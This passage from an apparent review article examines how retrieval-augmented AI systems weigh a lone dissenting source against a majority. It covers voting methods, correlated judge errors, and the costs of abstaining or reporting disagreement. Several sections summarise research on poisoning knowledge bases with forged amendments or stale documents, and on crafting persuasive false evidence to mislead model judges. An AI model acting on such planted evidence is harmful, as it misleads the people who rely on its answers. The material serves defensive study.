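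Another way to limit regressions is to treat the majority's lead as evidence that the dissenter has to overcome. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, do this for repeated answers from one model. The model solves the problem again in two ways, once after stating its own interpretation of the question and once after reading the interpretation behind one of the competing answers. The score for the second most common answer is

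log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r × log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + s × log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

Here b₁ and b₂ are the original votes for the leading answer and its rival, f and g are the votes in the two new rounds, and r and s reduce the weight of a round if many of its responses support neither answer. ARBITER overrides the vote if the score is positive.

In one of the paper's examples, the original vote was 18 to 4 against the rival, which contributes log(5/19) = −1.34. The new rounds favored the rival by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0, which contribute 0.44 and 1.61 at full weight. The total is about 0.7, so the rival wins. Because each round contributes one logarithm of a ratio, 100 new responses would count for little more than ten in the same proportions, which is a sensible precaution when all the responses come from one model.

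ARBITER raised a small Llama model's accuracy on high-school mathematics by about 4 points. The researchers found that many methods that were more direct, including asking the model to review its own answers, made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

### When all the judges agree

A method that looks for disagreement can't catch a unanimous mistake. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models accept or reject short factual claims from memory. The false claims were true ones with a number or a name changed. Of the false claims with a changed number that GPT-4o could detect, the three models unanimously accepted 15.9 percent, about three times as many as independent errors would have produced. For changed names the share was only 3.1 percent, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

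JuryProbe first tests a panel on a sample of claims already known to be false. It treats the panel as high-risk if all three of these conditions hold:

- The average correlation between the judges' false acceptances is above 0.15.
- Unanimous false acceptances are more than 1.5 times as common as they would be if the judges' errors were independent.
- An excess this large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

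When a panel is high-risk, the same judges review every claim it accepted by majority again, with a trusted reference text. Otherwise the panel's decisions stand. The table shows the results for claims with altered numbers. Each judgment is one model's reading of one claim with its reference.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judgments with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
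| Majority vote from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

JuryProbe eliminated the false acceptances but recovered none of the true claims the panel had rejected, because it never checks rejections. It therefore protects against hijacks but not suppression. Checking every claim would have required about 149 more references per test and recovered about 63 true claims, which is worthwhile if a recovered claim is worth more than about 2.4 references.

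These references were ideal because they came with the dataset. When Zhou and Lin used a basic keyword search to find references for scientific claims, false acceptances still fell from 21 to about 2 percent. But acceptances of true claims also fell, from 60 to about 30 percent, because the search often failed to find the supporting text.

Checking claims against a reference can even increase errors. On claims that contradicted themselves, the panel rarely made an error from memory, and JuryProbe correctly did not intervene. When the same judges checked all of these claims against a reference, they accepted 13.8 percent of the false ones, compared with 1.3 percent from memory. The panel also has to be tested on the kind of claim that the system will handle later. A panel that looked safe on self-contradictory claims accepted up to 43 percent of false numbers.

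### Persuasive evidence

A system that lets a model weigh arguments is vulnerable to anyone who can write a convincing one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which the models could check against the image. The models rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only about 30 percent of those that came with a plausible one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than ordinary explanations.

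The models also rejected fewer right answers when the answers came with explanations, and their ability to tell right from wrong didn't clearly change. The explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any answer. The effect was much larger in open models than in commercial ones. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations.

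Attackers can also tailor false evidence to a model. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one model to draft evidence for a false claim, a second to find conflicts with well-known facts, and a third to remove those conflicts. After three rounds, GPT-5's average belief in subtly false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. Across seven models, belief in false claims rose by 93 percent on average.

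Investigating every well-written dissent would be expensive. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a false article looks worth checking, verifying it costs an AI agent 3 to 169 times as much as it cost to generate. An attacker could therefore exhaust a system's budget for checking without changing any of its answers.

### Evidence that can justify an override

The odds rule shows what a dissenter's evidence has to achieve. The odds that the dissenter is right get multiplied by

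P(evidence of this kind if the dissenter is right) / P(evidence of this kind if the dissenter is wrong)

If three independent reports contradict a fourth, and each has an accuracy of 0.7, the dissenter has a probability of about 0.16 of being right. A well-written argument raises that only to 0.18 if such arguments accompany 95 percent of correct dissents and 80 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.19. A successful check raises it to 0.90 if such checks succeed for 95 percent of correct dissents but only 2 percent of false ones, a ratio of 47.5. The argument may read better than the report of the check, but it is weaker evidence because nearly anyone can write one, even for a false claim.

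A calculation is good evidence if the system can run it again. The system should write its own program instead of running one from the page, because a program from the page could be unsafe or could be written to print whatever a forger wants. It also has to check the inputs, since averaging invented measurements correctly still gives an invented result.

A primary record, such as a court judgment or a company's filed accounts, can outweigh any number of pages that describe it. The system should fetch the record from the body that keeps it, since a dissenting page can misquote it or invent one. Records contain errors, but a forger would have to break into the archive to plant an error. A record can also serve as one of the trusted observations that semi-verified learning needs.

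A dated correction can explain why nine older sources agree but are all out of date. Models don't reliably infer from dates that a source is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models an old recommendation and asked about it as of two dates, one before and one after it was withdrawn. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the appropriate answer for both dates on all 50 items, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on at least 47. A useful correction therefore identifies the statement it replaces and the date of the change.

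In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) planted false amendment notices in a collection of UK building rules, and the LightRAG system repeated them in every answer tested. Because anyone can forge an amendment, a system should confirm it with the body that issues the rules before letting it overturn older documents.

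A flaw in a source that the majority shares can undermine many reports at once. Eddy Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria, for example, counts for little once a reader knows that his method was unsuited to detecting them. But exposing a flaw removes support for the majority without adding any for the dissenter. If three reports rest entirely on a worthless study, and one independent report with an accuracy of 0.7 contradicts them, the probability that the dissenter is right rises only to 0.7. Any report with its own evidence keeps its weight. The flaw also has to be checkable, because an attacker can falsely claim that a sound study is flawed.

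Software can enforce part of this standard. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program accepts a model's verdict that a claim is true or false only if the model has identified at least one passage supporting it, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This stops a model from overriding a consensus on a vague impression, though the passage it identifies may still be a forgery.

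### What each error costs

Even good evidence leaves some doubt, so a system needs a threshold for overriding the majority. Let q be the probability that the dissenter is right, and suppose that otherwise the majority is. If a hijack costs H and a suppression costs S, overriding has the lower expected cost when

q > H / (H + S)

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is one half. If a hijack is nine times as costly, it is 0.9.

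He et al. assume a regression does exactly as much harm as a rescue does good. Their counts give a different ranking of the methods under other assumptions. The table shows each method's total benefit over a plain majority vote, in units of the harm from one regression.

| Value of one rescue | Minority Sentinel | GPT-4o as judge | Always side with the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −80 | −476 |
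| 1 | +30 | −24 | −336 |
| 3 | +108 | +116 | +14 |
| 5 | +186 | +256 | +364 |

When a rescue is worth 0.2, the best policy is never to override the majority. At 3, the judge that lowered accuracy becomes the best of the three methods, and at 5, the best policy is always to side with the minority. Minority Sentinel would also do better at the higher values if its developers lowered its threshold to match.

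The right threshold can therefore differ between questions, even within one system. Suppose one page reports that a manufacturer has recalled a child's car seat, and several other pages describe the seat as safe. If ignoring a real recall is 20 times as bad as checking the serial number needlessly, the system should tell the parent to check whenever the probability of a recall is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If one page instead recommends doubling the usual dose of a drug, and following false advice would be 20 times as bad as missing a better dose, the system should pass on the advice only when the probability that it is correct is above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

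## Reporting a disagreement instead of settling it

The threshold for overriding a majority applies when the system picks a side. The system can instead decline to answer, report more than one answer, or look for more evidence. The best choice depends on how likely the leading answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### When to answer and when to keep looking

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the leading answer is right with probability p, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than zero when

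p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4, the system should give an answer only if its probability of being correct is at least 0.8. If three independent reports contradict a fourth, and all four have an accuracy of 0.7, the majority answer has a 0.845 probability of being correct, so the system should give it. If the three are copies of one report, the probability is 0.5 and the system should abstain. Learning that reports share an origin can therefore make the system abstain when it would otherwise have answered, even without a new report.

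*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to grading. If models should answer only when their confidence is above t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 9 points when t = 0.9. Most tests deduct nothing, so a guess can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper lists, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on such tests reward guessing, which may partly explain why models so rarely abstain when documents conflict.

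The right value of c depends partly on what readers do with an answer. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a study of health questions, people did worse when an AI overview above the search results contained a wrong answer. The paper notes that people tend to adopt a prominently displayed view uncritically. The value of c also affects which system looks best. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine systems on yes-or-no questions and found them similarly accurate when they gave a definite answer. Language models were undecided much more often than search engines, so the ranking changed when undecided outputs were counted as errors, which is equivalent to setting c to zero.

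Presenting both answers is usually more useful than silence. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and a report of both answers scores v, then a system should give a single answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds (c + v)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and v = 0.3, that threshold is 0.86, so a system that gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.845 should report the disagreement, provided it can describe it well, instead of giving only that answer.

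Searching further is worthwhile if the result could change what the system does. Suppose two answers are equally likely and a check identifies the right one 95 percent of the time. After the check, the system can answer and score 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 points on average, so the check is worth up to 0.75 points in time and money. If the check were right only 70 percent of the time, the system would still be below the 0.8 threshold and would have to abstain.

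With the leading answer at a probability of 0.845, the system could answer immediately and score 0.225 on average. Running the 95-percent-accurate check first would raise that average to about 0.77. If the check contradicts the leading answer, the dissenter's probability rises to about 0.78, which is just below the threshold for answering, so the system should abstain or run another check.

### RAMDocs and MADAM-RAG

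RAMDocs, Wang and colleagues' dataset that includes the question about Michael Jordan's birth year, tests how well systems handle several kinds of conflict at once. Each question has one to three valid answers, up to two documents with false information and up to two irrelevant documents. On average, a question comes with 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

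Their system, MADAM-RAG, works in rounds:

1. A separate agent reads each document and answers the question from that document alone. All the agents run on the same language model.
2. Another model call, the aggregator, reads the agents' answers and explanations. It lists every answer it considers correct and explains why, or replies "unknown".
3. Each agent receives this summary, looks at its own document again, and keeps or revises its answer.
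4. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The first round keeps the documents separate, as RobustRAG does, so a common answer can't displace a rare one before an agent has read it. This protection is weaker in later rounds because every agent receives the same summary.

The aggregator's instructions include the Michael Jordan question as a worked example. The example answer keeps 1963 and 1956 and drops the false date, 1998. One agent gives no birth year but mentions that the basketball player won a college championship in 1982 and entered the NBA in 1984, which rules out 1998. The example's explanation describes this agent's answer as useless and simply states that 1963 is correct. The example therefore gives the right result, but not how to use the other documents to reach it.

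The table shows the percentage of correct responses on RAMDocs, FaithEval and AmbigDocs. FaithEval's questions have a single right answer and come with subtly false documents. AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions and no planted falsehoods. "One prompt" means ordinary RAG.

| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs, one prompt | MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
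| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 51.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did better everywhere, but the gains on RAMDocs were small. Llama's gain of 1.8 points amounts to nine questions out of 500. Further debate hardly improved the lists of answers on RAMDocs. Between the first round and the third, the share of listed answers that were right rose from 67.4 percent to 68.6 percent, while the share of valid answers that made the list fell slightly.

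Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each answer. In one test, 200 questions each had two valid answers and no false or irrelevant documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, ordinary RAG's score fell by up to 8 percent because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score fell less.

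In a second test, two valid answers had one document each, and the researchers added one to three documents that supported a false answer. Ordinary RAG's score fell by 46 percent. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it stayed the highest however many of these documents were added. So MADAM-RAG is fairly good at keeping a valid answer that only one document supports, but it still struggles when a false answer has more support than a true one.

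Later work suggests where such systems go wrong. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a Chinese-English version, did better than single prompts on text written from templates but worse on more natural text. A version given the correct reading of each document still scored perfectly, so the errors came from reading the documents rather than combining the answers. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models tended to discard too much evidence when they judged it all at once, and kept more when they first located each conflict.

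### The price of staying undecided

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested several designs on 921 questions, using GPT-5-mini for all of them. For each question, Korn planted one false document that described the sources for the right answer as out of date. Ordinary RAG and MADAM-RAG each read ten documents, while a third system could run any number of searches. The table shows how the systems responded to the attack. Its last column scores the responses with c = 4, counting an undecided response as zero.

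| System | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 16.5% | 11.0% | 72.5% | −2.74 |
| RAG with further searches | 51.5% | 19.2% | 29.3% | −0.66 |
| MADAM-RAG | 26.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | +0.21 |

Korn's headline figures give a different impression, with the attack succeeding against MADAM-RAG on 51.9 percent of questions. But only 14 of MADAM-RAG's 921 responses gave the wrong answer outright. Nearly all the others counted as successes must have presented the false answer without endorsing it. It is disputed whether a system that reports a disagreement this way has failed.

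Even without an attack, MADAM-RAG was undecided on 41.4 percent of questions and right on only 56.6 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for ordinary RAG. Korn describes this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. With c = 4, MADAM-RAG becomes the better of the two once somewhere between 4 and 13 percent of questions have a planted document like these. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of ordinary RAG's other responses were wrong rather than undecided. Korn's version used a different model from the original and showed agents each other's answers instead of a summary, so the original design may be undecided less often.

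Further searches helped most against a false document that simply stated the wrong answer. This document misled ordinary RAG 49.3 percent of the time and the system with further searches 14.9 percent, counting only questions that each system could otherwise answer and for which the search found the document. The median response time rose from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. Further searches helped less when the document also attacked the credibility of other sources. In that case, 63 percent of the wrong answers from the system with further searches repeated some of the attacker's wording, compared with 34 percent for ordinary RAG. An extra search needs to find independent evidence, because otherwise it may just return the same persuasive page.

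### Measuring unacknowledged conflict

*ConflictScore* proposes a way to measure whether a written answer admits that its sources disagree:

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Partial support counts as support.
3. The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second, CS-R, is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict the claim, averaged over claims.

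A lower ratio is better. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list exceptions, such as severe allergies. Two documents support the claim "everyone should get vaccinated" and two oppose it, so its ratio is 0.5. All four at least partly support the claim "most people should get vaccinated, but some people with allergies should not," so its ratio is zero.

The two scores treat a lone dissenter differently. If nine documents say X and one says Y, CS-C counts a flat statement of either answer as a full conflict, while CS-R scores X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. Training a model to minimize CS-R would teach it to give the majority answer whenever it didn't hedge. Every document also counts equally, so nine copies of the same press release count as nine documents.

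In the labeling step, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly determined whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93.5 percent of 2,293 examples. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the datasets' labels.

The researchers then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested topics and asked for short reports. About half of the claims had unacknowledged conflicts: 51 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54 percent for Qwen3-32B. Asking the models to hedge lowered these figures by at most 2 percentage points, and more detailed instructions raised Qwen's to 56 percent. These figures may be high partly because of how conflicts are counted. A sentence such as "A found X, while B found Y" acknowledges the disagreement, but if the software splits it into two claims, each may count as an unacknowledged conflict.

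The scores can also be used as feedback. Models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions using ten Google results, then received a list of the conflicts behind their answers and answered again. The table shows accuracy for all questions, but rescues and regressions only for questions where the method found a conflict. The control prompt was an instruction to consider the evidence carefully, with no list of conflicts.

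| Model | First answer | Control prompt | With conflict feedback | Rescues | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 | 3 |

The feedback improved every model's answers, though part of the gain came from the extra care that the control prompt also encouraged. In one regression, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After the feedback, it abandoned that answer because several authoritative-looking documents said chewing was illegal too.

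### False balance

Reporting every dissent can lead to false balance, a well-known problem in journalism where two views are presented as roughly equal when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger, whose alternative is "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

Stating how much support each side has may not be enough to convey a consensus. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people the exact percentages of a panel of economists who agreed and disagreed with a statement. On one statement about carbon taxes, 93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side. Compared with those who saw only the percentages, they perceived less agreement among the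 economists on issues with a strong consensus, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) found something similar using a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. Across three experiments with 887 participants, mostly students, a debate with five advocates of the vaccine and one opponent limited the opposing side's influence no better than a debate with three on each side. Rebutting the opponent's arguments did help, as did warning participants about false balance before the debate. In one of the two experiments that tested the warning, however, it protected people's intention to get vaccinated but not their general attitude.

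A summary of expert opinion can still be useful. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a study in which readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change when a statement emphasized the expert consensus. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since such a statement can reduce the effect of a dissenting comment without removing it.

Language models don't necessarily add false balance by default. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) had users express doubt about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models. None responded by treating the scientific consensus as one view among several. When the user was skeptical, a Llama model defended the consensus on climate more firmly but rebutted myths about vaccines less firmly. The test didn't include conflicting documents.

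Leaving out dissent has drawbacks too. A reader who never learns of a correct minority view has no reason to investigate it, and some readers want to know about disagreement. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw an AI summary that conflicted with user reviews more often judged the information insufficient, and participants asked to see how the ratings were distributed.

A system can reasonably mention a claim on weaker evidence than it would need to adopt it. If mentioning a correct dissent does nine times as much good as mentioning a false one does harm, the system should mention any dissent with a probability above 0.1. The lone report against three independent ones has a probability of 0.155, so the system should mention it. A lone report against nine has a probability of only about 0.001 if all ten are independent and equally accurate. But if the nine all rely on a single source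 and add nothing of their own, the probability is 0.5, and leaving out the dissenter would be a serious mistake. A system that decides what to mention by counting pages can therefore leave out a correct dissent, as it would have done with Marshall and Warren.

An attacker can exploit a system that reports disagreements, because getting a claim mentioned is easier than getting it accepted. How much the attacker gains depends on what the system writes about the claim.

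### What a useful report of dissent contains

A sentence such as "some sources disagree" tells a reader almost nothing. It lends a joke the same standing as a clinical study. A better report says which answer the evidence favors and how strongly, then gives four facts about the dissent:

- what exactly the dissenter claims, and which part of the majority's answer it contradicts
- where the claim originated
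- how many independent evidence roots each side has, as far as the system can tell
- what observation, record or calculation would decide between them.

The system should describe the disagreement in its own words, and it should repeat a page's claim that competing sources are outdated only if it has confirmed that claim. Schmid and colleagues' results suggest adding the best available rebuttal when there is one, since telling the audience how many sources were on each side did little to protect them.

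In 1984, a patient might have read in such a report that most specialists blamed stomach acid for ulcers and that drugs which reduced acid healed them. The report would also have included a single study in which two researchers in Perth examined 100 people and found bacteria in almost all of those with ulcers. It would have explained that doctors could test whether the bacteria caused ulcers by eliminating the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers came back. A patient whose ulcer kept returning would have had good reason to ask about that.

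For Germain's hot-dog ranking, the report would say that the claim began on the winner's own website, that every other page the system found repeats it, and that the organizers of the supposed South Dakota contest could confirm whether it took place. The report would still include the ranking, but few readers would believe it.
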